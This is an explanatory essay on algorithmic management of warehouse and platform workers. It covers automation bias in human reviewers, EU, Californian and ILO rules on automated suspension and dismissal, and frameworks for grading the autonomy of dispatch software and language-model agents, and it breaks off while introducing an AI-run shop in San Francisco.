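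Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists followed bad suggestions less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

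The effect is not always that large. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed research on decision aids in health care and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

The size of the effect could be quite different for a warehouse supervisor or a platform's fraud reviewer than for the radiologists. It might be worse, because the radiologists had the whole image and weren't working through 2,000 cases a day, while a reviewer may see only a score and a few trips that the software has selected. On the other hand, a supervisor knows the workers and may have seen the conveyor stop, and a radiologist gets no such context from a scan.

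I suspect automation bias and the merchants' excessive overrides are compatible, because people can trust a system too much on tasks they find hard to judge and too little on tasks where they consider themselves experts. Whether or not that is right, telling reviewers to be more sceptical is a poor remedy, since they need to be sceptical about the right cases.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

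Some critics argue that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He and Yiling Chen had already found signs of this in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an experiment in which people predicted how criminal defendants would behave. Even with an algorithm's advice, participants made worse predictions than the algorithm did alone, and could not judge its accuracy.

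Green's main worry is that, if oversight doesn't work, a rule permitting a questionable algorithm as long as a human checks it will still make the algorithm seem safe to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. He would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say on the plan.

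Research on employees supports the point about blame. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in health care, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Bank staff had to explain loan refusals to customers even though an automated system had made the decisions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority, because workers answer for outcomes they no longer control. A supervisor who delivers a software-generated warning is in much the same position. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* also raises the question of whether the managers' kindness gives the system a "moral alibi", since it makes harsh rules more tolerable without changing them.

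Green's argument is about governments and may apply only partly to employers. A public agency can decide not to use an algorithm and go back to its old procedure, but a ride-hailing platform with hundreds of thousands of drivers has none to go back to. A rule against automated suspension would therefore probably lead the platform to hire reviewers anyway. The kind of evidence Green demands would then help to show how good those reviewers are.

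Reviewers do correct some errors. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees got false records cleared, though less often than they should have. Without a manager to talk to, they would have had no way to explain a broken scanner. The alternative to imperfect oversight might be no oversight, and a worker who has just been blocked would surely prefer a reviewer who is right 30 per cent of the time to no reviewer.

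But that reply holds only if the company would use the same software with or without the reviewer. If the company would not have automated dismissals without promising human review, then weak review has made workers worse off, even though it spares a few of them. In the invented example, Warehouse A's reviewers spare 30 workers an undeserved warning. If the company adopted the software only because reviewers would check it, the 70 undeserved warnings they missed result partly from the promise of review. I know of no study that shows which situation is more common among employers.

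### Measurements that would show whether review works

A platform or warehouse could assess its reviewers at modest cost. The simplest measure is the time they spend on each case, which the software can log along with the files they open. The spread of these times matters more than the average. If a reviewer upholds most suspensions in ten seconds without opening the trip records, she cannot have considered those cases. A long review time is weaker evidence that she did, since she may have left the file open while doing something else.

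Seeded errors test judgement directly. The company takes old cases with known answers, alters some so that the flag is wrong, and mixes them in with the reviewers' normal work, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, they probably catch between 80 and 97 per cent of similar mistakes. The company should also add correct flags, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything. The cases are copies, so the test need not harm any real worker. The main weakness is that the company can only plant mistakes it has thought of, so a reviewer might spot every closed bridge and still miss a software fault that nobody has noticed yet.

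Appeals can uncover some of those faults, as long as someone other than the original reviewer decides them. Suppose reviewers uphold 1,000 suspensions, 40 drivers appeal and 20 of them win. That 50% success rate can't be applied to all 1,000 suspensions, because drivers with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The other 960 may include very few mistakes, or many that went unchallenged because the drivers didn't know they could appeal or had already found other work. The company could estimate how many by having an independent person re-examine a random 100 of the 960, with access to the full records and a chance to hear from the drivers. When the Amsterdam appeal court called Uber's review symbolic, it found no such contact with drivers.

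How a company treats reviewers who disagree with the software also matters. It can check whether those who overturn more flags get worse appraisals, fewer promotions or more questions from their managers, even when their reversals turn out to be correct. The effort required to disagree can also influence reviewers. If upholding a flag takes one click and overturning it takes a five-minute form, a reviewer with 63 seconds per case spends the time allotted for almost five cases on the form alone. She may learn to uphold most flags even if she is free to overturn any of them.

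## How newer laws sort systems by what they decide

The Dutch case against Uber depended on whether a person took part in each suspension. Newer laws mostly start from the type of decision and set different duties for each of the decisions that matter most to workers, such as dismissals and the allocation of jobs. How far the company has automated a decision usually determines how it must comply rather than whether the law applies.

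### The EU Platform Work Directive

The clearest example is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which defines two kinds of software. Automated monitoring systems carry out or support the electronic monitoring, supervision or evaluation of people's work. Automated decision-making systems "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people who work through a platform. The definition's examples include decisions about recruitment, access to assignments, the price of a single assignment, working time, promotion and account suspension.

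Because of the word "support", the directive covers software that recommends that an employee suspend a driver, as well as software that suspends the driver by itself. A platform therefore can't avoid the directive's duties by having a person make the final decision. This largely answers Metikoš's objection that the Dutch reading of Article 22 lets employers avoid explaining their software in that way.

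The directive's examples should also settle some arguments about dispatch, because they include access to work assignments. Two Amsterdam courts disagreed about whether matching drivers with riders significantly affects drivers.

The duties become stricter as the decisions become more harmful. At the lowest level, a platform must tell workers which categories of decision its software makes or supports, the main parameters it uses, and how much weight each has. The platform must provide this information by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks.

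At least every two years, the platform must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating how individual decisions affect workers. This suits dispatch better than reviewing single decisions would. A driver whose average pay per trip falls from €10 to €9 has little to gain from contesting any one trip, but an evaluation could reveal the pattern. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it.

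The staff who do this work must have the training and authority to override the software, and the platform must not punish them for using that authority. Some of Amazon's Polish managers needed that kind of protection, although the directive probably wouldn't cover their warehouses.

Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports, and can then ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension, a refusal to pay or a similar decision by the day it takes effect. It has two weeks to answer a request for review, and must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If that phrase refers to the original decision, the deadline is odd, because a driver who complained on day 10 could get an answer on day 24, ten days after the correction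 was due.

Under the directive's strictest rule, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". Unlike Article 22, the rule has no exceptions for consent or contractual necessity. It also covers suspensions of any length, so Uber's argument that its fraud suspensions were usually brief would be much weaker under the directive.

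Platforms have a reasonable objection to this. If someone steals a driver's login at 3 a.m. and starts accepting passengers, the platform will want to block the account immediately, but under the directive it needs an employee on duty to do so. A large company can afford a night shift more easily than a small one.

The directive doesn't specify what the human must do before suspending someone. Its requirements for training and authority apply to the staff who oversee and evaluate the system, but not expressly to the person who decides. An employee who approves every suspension in two seconds could arguably still count as having made each decision. Courts may borrow the GDPR's test of meaningful involvement, but the doubts about how often reviewers change outcomes in practice apply here too.

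### Which countries met the deadline

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a government does so, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private company, though they can still rely on the GDPR.

Most governments missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had transposed the directive by late November, and that eight countries had not published a draft. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) named the same three countries in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* and reported that about half of the other 24 were debating bills. The two reports are not independent, because Simet works for Human Rights Watch.

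On 3 December, Stawiska reported on the news site EUobserver that four EU countries had met the deadline to implement the directive (*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). An Italian summary of the article, Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), names Lithuania as the fourth. A Hungarian summary, 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had transposed parts of the directive, and that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status.

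Estonia's parliament passed its platform work law by 51 votes to 22 in November. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that the government kept to the directive's minimum after lobbying by Bolt and Wolt. Even so, the law allows only a human to restrict, suspend or close an account, and it gives platforms 14 days to respond to a request for review.

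The European Commission can take governments to court for transposing a directive late. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers. It also suspects some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform directive, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

### Purpose before oversight in the AI Act

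The EU's AI Act applies well beyond platforms, but only to software that counts as an AI system. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), such a system must be machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Autonomy therefore helps determine whether the Act applies, but a more autonomous system doesn't automatically fall into a stricter category.

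The Act uses a system's intended purpose to decide whether it is high-risk. The entry on managing workers, which SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide* quotes, covers three groups of systems:

- systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work, promotion or termination
- systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits
- systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

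Adding a human does not take a system off this list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on which the Commission consulted in May 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement can't change what a company intends to use the system for. However, McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that the human's role can help to show that the software does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished, and such systems may be exempt.

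The exemption will rarely apply to warehouse and platform software, because systems that profile people don't qualify under the Act, and a productivity score counts as profiling. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the rules could cover a system that marks workers down for declining shifts or rates them on deliveries per hour, but not monitoring for health and safety.

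The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the company that builds the system must design it so that people can understand its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. An employer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Human involvement has a different effect under GDPR Article 22, where the prohibition on solely automated decisions doesn't apply if a person genuinely considers the case. A system that is high-risk under the AI Act remains high-risk even when a person oversees it.

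None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in May the EU agreed in principle to postpone them, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the change became law in July. The duties for employment systems now apply from 2 December 2027, the first of the new dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

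### A dispatcher that only solves an optimisation problem

The definition of an AI system is hard to apply to dispatch. The batch matcher, for example, paired two drivers with two riders by finding the lowest total pickup time. It works fast and without an employee, so it is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether it infers anything.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) suggest that the dispatcher may not count as an AI system. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) lists systems for improving mathematical optimisation among four types that may fall outside the definition, because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, the Commission reasons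 that such systems do no more than "basic data processing". One of its examples is a satellite telecommunications system, which, like the dispatcher, shares out a limited resource among competing users. This similarity supports excluding the dispatcher from the definition.

In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objects that the guidelines are inconsistent because another paragraph accepts "the optimisation of some cost function" as a possible objective of an AI system. Minimising total pickup time fits that description. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could follow either passage.

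Besides running an optimiser, a real dispatch system has to estimate how long each driver will take to reach each rider. If a model trained on past journeys makes those estimates, the system as a whole is probably an AI system. It would still be high-risk only if its purpose matched one on the list. A driver's location and the traffic are hardly personal traits, though a driver's record of declining trips is clearly individual behaviour.

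These two tests can produce strange results. Compare three dispatchers:

- The first minimises pickup time with a standard algorithm. It is probably not an AI system, and it doesn't use behaviour or traits.
- The second learns the value of each place and time from past trips, as DiDi's does. It is almost certainly an AI system, but may not be high-risk if it treats every driver in the same place alike.
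- The third uses the same standard algorithm as the first, but engineers have added a penalty for drivers who often decline trips. It allocates work by behaviour, yet might escape the Act because its mathematics is too simple.

The third dispatcher gives drivers the most to worry about. The AI Act has the same difficulty with fixed rules because, as CMS explains, its definition of an AI system leaves out systems that only execute rules written by people. Software that blocks every driver whose average rating falls below 4.6 would probably fall outside the Act, even though it can end someone's income. The Platform Work Directive covers that software and all three dispatchers because it applies regardless of how software reaches its decisions.

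### The gap for warehouses

The Platform Work Directive leaves out most warehouses because it applies to digital labour platforms. To qualify as one, a business must provide a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, at the recipient's request. Organising individuals' paid work must be an essential component of that service, and the business must use automated monitoring or decision-making systems.

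A warehouse that picks and packs orders for its own online shop easily meets the last condition. The argument that it also meets the others is weak for an ordinary retailer. Although a customer orders through a website and somebody has to pick the order, the customer is buying goods rather than the picker's time. The argument would be stronger for an app that sends temporary workers to warehouses shift by shift.

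Two workers managed by similar software could therefore have very different rights. A courier whose app suspends her could insist that a human make the decision and give written reasons. A warehouse picker in the same city would have to rely on the GDPR, ordinary employment law, any works council agreement and, from December 2027, the AI Act.

Governments may extend the directive's rules to other workers, but Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported in September that the German labour ministry did not plan to extend them beyond platform work. This gap is less serious in Germany, where works councils give employees a say over monitoring technology, than in countries where employees have none.

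In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workplaces in general, which could close the gap. The Parliament can't start legislation itself, and the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. No general EU law was in force when the platform directive's deadline passed a year later.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California has done almost the opposite, with a law that protects warehouse employees better than it protects drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first such law in the United States.

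Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts that the California legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that SB 7 required employers to notify workers about even harmless tools and restricted the use of software too broadly. The new law, SB 947, requires a notice only after an employer has relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

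The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. The definition excludes calculators and databases. Software that ranks workers by their pick rates fits the words "data analytics" well enough, though an employer might argue that a pick rate is only a calculation.

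The law distinguishes two degrees of reliance on the software:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on the software for a disciplinary or termination decision.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on the software must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

The degree of automation therefore matters only once the type of decision has brought a case under these rules. The title of CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) sums up the employer's position.

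Corroboration could demand more of a reviewer than approval, because the reviewer has to look for support, but the law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the score. For the picker whose half hour of moving bins went unrecorded, checking her scans again would only confirm the rate that was too low. Only a conversation with her or her supervisor would reveal the mistake, and the law lists witness interviews as an option without requiring them.

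Workers get some help with proof. Once someone shows that an employer used such software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly held Uber's lack of records against the company. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and workers have no right to sue under the law, which leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that offers its own protection from algorithmic management.

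The final version of California's SB 947 probably protects drivers less than an earlier version did. *SB 947* (2026), an April analysis by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, described rules for "disciplinary, termination, or deactivation decisions". The main rules in the final version mention only discipline and termination, and protect an "employee". The word "deactivation" remains in the clause on proof, perhaps by accident. The law defines employment broadly enough for a driver to argue that she is covered, but another California law treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors.

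### Quota laws

A separate set of American laws regulates the quotas that large warehouse employers set. California passed the first in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since adopted similar ones. Under California's law, the employer must give each worker a written description of every quota, and may not set one that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. It may not punish anyone for missing a quota that it did not disclose or that breaks these limits. A worker who thinks a quota has prevented her from taking breaks can ask for her own work-speed data.

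These laws do not depend on automation, so a quota of 80 items an hour is subject to the same rules whether a manager wrote it on a whiteboard or software recalculates it every week. This makes the laws simple to apply but also limits them. They set no maximum pace, so an employer can raise a target from 200 items to 400 if workers can still take their breaks. SB 947 leaves these laws in place. An employer can use its SB 947 notices to satisfy similar notice rules elsewhere in state law, but not to satisfy rules about quotas.

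### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*).

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers employed and self-employed workers. Platforms must tell them about automated systems that monitor work, evaluate it or generate decisions about it. When a system generates a significant decision that harms a worker's access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. If the decision concerns unpaid money, suspension, deactivation or termination, the worker can also ask for a review "as appropriate". The ILO's summary, *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform*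 (2026), notes that the text never mentions artificial intelligence, so a platform can't avoid the convention by using simple software.

The convention is weaker than the EU directive in two ways. Its rights to explanation and review apply to decisions that a system generates, but not to those it merely supports, so a platform could claim that its software only recommends suspensions and that an employee makes the decision. The convention also doesn't reserve any decision for a human, requiring only "appropriate human involvement" when platforms provide explanations and reviews.

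De Stefano argues that a review must mean a person can consider the worker's account and reverse the outcome, because software that re-ran the same calculation would reach the same answer. This is a sensible reading, but he advised the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may remember the compromise differently. He acknowledges that the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed this article behind closed doors.

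The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force a year after the second ratification. It could not have taken effect anywhere before June 2027.

### One dismissal and one job offer

The table applies each law to two cases. In the first, software flags a worker for poor results, and a manager looks at the score and dismisses her. In the second, software sends a worker her next job, and no one else is involved.

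| Law | Dismissal | Job offer | Typical warehouse employee covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Allowed if the manager genuinely considers the case | Needs an exception if the effect is significant | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive, once transposed | A human must decide; written reasons and a review on request | No human needed beforehand; explanation on request and an evaluation every two years | Usually not |
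| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk if the software is an AI system, so oversight is compulsory | High-risk if an AI system allocates jobs by behaviour or traits | Yes |
| California SB 947, from July 2027 | A person must corroborate the score; notice to the worker | No specific duty | Yes |
| California's quota law | Unlawful if she missed a quota that was secret or prevented breaks | No rule on the job, only on the pace | Yes, at large employers |
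| ILO convention, where ratified | Explanation and review if the software generated the decision | Explanation if the decision is significant and harmful | Usually not |

Dismissal gets the closest attention in almost every row, although the job offer is far more automated. This makes sense for a single decision, because losing a job matters more than losing a trip. It is also practical, because workers can tell when their accounts stop working, whereas the Amsterdam cases showed how hard it is to establish what a reviewer in Kraków did.

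Sorting systems by what they decide has a weakness, because a platform can punish a worker by offering less work. Suppose a driver normally earns €200 a night. If the platform suspends her for one night, she loses €200, and the directive requires a human to make that decision. If the software instead halves her work for two nights, she loses the same amount, but the platform may say it has only allocated trips.

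The driver can rely on the directive's phrase "equivalent detriment" if she can show what happened. De Stefano interprets the ILO convention similarly and would treat hiding or downgrading an account as a form of suspension. To use either argument, she first has to notice that her offers have fallen because of her record and not because demand is low. Estonia's new law should help, because it requires platforms to tell workers whether declining orders or receiving low ratings reduces their future offers.

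## How these systems compare with language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a large language model to plan a multi-step task and software tools to carry it out. If a warehouse manager asks one to make sure Saturday is fully staffed, it might read the rota, find two gaps, message the employees who are free and fill one gap. It might then look up the price of a temporary worker and ask the manager whether to book one. Nobody wrote these steps down in advance, whereas a dispatch system takes the same kind of step thousands of times an hour.

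Researchers have published several ways to classify language-model agents. Their worked examples are mostly research assistants, coding tools, a game-playing agent and a driverless car, so applying the classifications to software that manages workers takes some inference.

### Autonomy and agency as separate settings

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. The table applies these levels to the Saturday rota.

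| Level | User's role | What happens on the rota |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans the rota and asks the agent who is free |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager phones some employees while the agent messages others, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work but asks whether the manager prefers overtime or temporary staff |
| 4 | Approver | The agent fills the gaps and asks only when it gets stuck or wants to spend money |
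| 5 | Observer | The agent staffs Saturday by itself, and the manager can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the model's capability, so the same model could run at any of these levels. A person has less control at Level 5 than under human supervision, because an observer can only stop the whole agent, whereas a supervisor can undo one bad booking.

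Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They count any impetus for action as an intention, so that the word can apply to software. An agent's tools limit its agency. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs constantly in the background, doing sums without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

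A dispatch system resembles the calculator agent. It can do little except offer trips to drivers, yet it works all night without an employee approving anything. Low agency limits the kinds of things a system can do to people, but not how much each one matters. A dispatch system's decisions can cost a driver a night's pay, which a calculator's sums rarely do.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by running it without help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a pass mark. A delivery platform could try this in a simulation. If the pass mark is 95 per cent of orders arriving on time, software that achieves 97 per cent alone is at level 5. Software that achieves only 90 per cent alone, and passes once human dispatchers deal with late orders, is at a lower level. This test would measure how much help the software needs, which may differ from how much its designers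 allow for.

### What makes a system more agentic

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition of agency. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it exactly how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human in between.
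- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if its purpose were to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions a long way ahead.

A search engine scores low on autonomy because the user has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the summary. Software that produces a literature review when given only a topic scores higher.

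*The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four properties to define agentic systems, but it describes planning more strictly. The system must reason about how to approach a problem, construct a plan and execute it step by step. Dispatch software that estimates a driver's earnings for the rest of the evening, as DiDi's does, has some long-term planning by Chan and colleagues' definition because it makes predictions well ahead, but none by the Index's because it doesn't construct a plan.

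Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. A warehouse task allocator also stays inside its building, but it affects workers as well as parcels. It determines how far a picker walks and influences her work rate, which a supervisor may use against her. If the robots lack agency because their effects are so contained, that argument doesn't apply to the allocator.

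They also distinguish their subject from earlier research on automated decisions. They were interested in systems, such as those that use reinforcement learning, that make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods without human intervention. In 2023 they wrote that such systems had not yet been widely deployed to the public. By then, Lyft had been using learned dispatch everywhere for about two years. A city's ride market may be less open-ended than the environments they had in mind, but it is similar enough to make the two fields hard to separate.

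*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. Its autonomy scale adapts the scale used for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment it is in. A system in a simulation scores lowest, one that acts on the world through people scores higher, and one that moves physical objects itself scores highest. Goal complexity depends on whether the system has to break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality depends on how many kinds of task the system can do.

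Researchers still disagree about what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of measuring five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. It quotes definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic. A dispatch algorithm easily meets OpenAI's, which describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", but not Anthropic's, which requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. The survey also covers an older tradition that includes "reactive" agents, which follow fixed rules about what to do in each condition, so a program that blocks drivers with ratings below 4.6 would qualify.

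Liu and colleagues' 2026 framework for helping companies sort their own agents by risk uses a borrowed checklist of six properties. A system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perception and the ability to act. It is fully agentic if it also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping condition. A learned dispatcher has the first five properties. It probably lacks the sixth because it runs until someone turns it off, but that is little reason to consider it less risky.

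### Four systems compared

The grades in the table are inferences from how each system works. The dispatcher is a learned system, and the language-model agent is the one that arranges Saturday's staffing and has to ask before spending money.

| | Dispatcher | Warehouse task allocator | Scheduling recommender | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy from the firm's staff | High: nobody could approve matches made in seconds | High: supervisors see only exceptions | Low: a manager decides on the rota | Medium: it works alone until it wants to spend |
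| Agency | Low: it can only offer trips | Low: it can only choose items and routes | Low: it can only propose a rota | High: it can search, message people and make bookings |
| Underspecification | Medium: engineers set the reward, but not the value of each place | Low: engineers set the objective and how to calculate it | Low: the demand forecast and staffing rules largely determine the rota | High: it turns one sentence into a series of steps |
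| Directness of impact | High: offers reach drivers unchecked | High: pickers receive instructions at once | Low: nothing happens until a manager acts | Medium: messages go out directly, but spending waits |
| Goal-directedness | High: it maximises a numerical score | High: it seeks short routes without congestion | Medium: it fits staff to a forecast, but can't act on the result | High: it keeps working until the gaps are filled |
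| Long-term planning | Medium: it values later earnings but draws up no plan | Low: it assigns one item at a time | Medium: it predicts demand but takes no further steps | High: it revises its steps after a refusal |
| People affected | Very many: all the drivers in a city | Many: all the pickers on a site | Few: the staff of one shop | Few: the staff for one shift |

The dispatcher affects more people than the agent and involves employees less, but it has a narrower set of actions and an objective that engineers fixed in advance. The agent chooses its own steps, though the firm requires it to get permission for some of them. If the firm dropped that requirement, the same agent could book temporary workers without asking, and it would then have both high agency and high autonomy. A policy change couldn't give the dispatcher more agency, because someone would have to build it new tools.

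Although the dispatcher is narrow, it scores at least medium on all four of Chan and colleagues' criteria, because none of them directly measures how many different things a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale does measure this. The next table applies their grades, and its last row gives their own assessment of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, considered with tools.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
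|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 4: runs alone in ordinary conditions | 2 for one match, 3 for a month of them: acts through drivers | 2: one goal, but many linked choices | 1: only matches |
| Task allocator | 4: runs alone until there is an exception | 2 for one pick, 3 for a whole shift: acts through pickers | 1: one goal, pursued directly | 1: only assigns picks |
| Scheduling recommender | 1: automates one task under a manager's oversight | 2: a manager has to adopt the rota | 2: one goal with many constraints | 1: only rotas |
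| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3: carries out long sequences without direct supervision | 3: acts mostly through people, but can operate a computer | 4: coordinates several objectives | 3: works across several domains |

In this scheme, a dispatcher is therefore more autonomous than the language model but far less general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better, at least on goal complexity.

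The efficacy grades have a flaw when applied to software that manages workers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give software a lower grade if it can affect the physical world only through human interpretation, decisions or action. That makes sense for a medical system whose advice a doctor may reject. But a warehouse picker who follows a scanner's instructions is there to carry out the software's decisions, not to check them. If robots replaced the pickers, the same software would get a higher grade for acting on the world directly, even though it could harm fewer people.

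Liu and colleagues' framework treats reach differently. It scores twelve kinds of risk from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts a system in the highest tier. A system whose failures could affect the public gets a 3 for "blast radius", so a city's dispatcher would be in that tier even if it could only match drivers with riders. The checklist of six properties doesn't affect the tier. Liu and colleagues wrote the framework for AI agents, so companies would presumably not think of using it for a dispatcher, but it ranks the risks more sensibly than a measure of agency alone would.

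### Who counts as the user

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services. In ride-hailing that is the rider, so the framework grades the dispatcher by how far the rider takes part, a grade that matters little to the driver. The user could also be the company, because it first asked the software to run dispatch, or the driver, because she logged on and asked for work. Each choice can produce a different level, just as a trip offer's level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale depended on whether the driver or a manager was treated as the human.

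If the company is the user, its staff direct the service closely by setting the matching rules, but they take no part in individual matches. The company can tell a regulator that its employees control the system, and a driver can complain that no employee was involved in the trips it sent her. Both statements are true because they are about different tasks, so a single autonomy level can't express both.

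Workers may not fit on the scale. Even the observer, who has the smallest role in Feng and colleagues' scale, gets an activity log and an emergency off switch. A warehouse picker has neither. She can't see why the software chose her next item, and if she turned off her scanner, she would soon have to explain her idle time.

Feng and colleagues could fairly reply that they wrote their levels for developers deciding how an agent should deal with its user, and that they never claimed to describe everyone the agent affects. Companies and regulators will still need something else to describe a worker's position.

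Lee, Lee and Mutlu make a related criticism of research on agent autonomy, which is that the person who deals with a workplace system may not have chosen its level of autonomy and may not benefit from it. Five of the people they interviewed had their work directed or their decisions guided by a system, usually scheduling or other decision software rather than a language model. One, who worked for a chain, called the scheduling software "a new manager" and said a person now came in once a week to check that staff were following it.

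A recruiting director in the same study could accept the software's recommendations without explanation, but had to justify any rejection to his team. Most scales would still count him as the decision-maker. The scheduling recommender in the table gets a low grade for autonomy on the similar assumption that its manager really chooses. That grade is too low if the manager also has to justify only rejections.

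A description of a system's autonomy would be clearer if it stated separately what the firm's staff can change or stop and what workers can. Two statements are less convenient than a number, but neither group could use them to present the other's control over the system as its own.

### A shop with a language model as its manager

The most complete public trial of a language-model manager is a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, which the AI company Andon Labs opened in spring 2026. The owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna posted job advertisements, held phone interviews and chose whom to hire. The trade site blooloop reports that Luna also chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders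 Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's.

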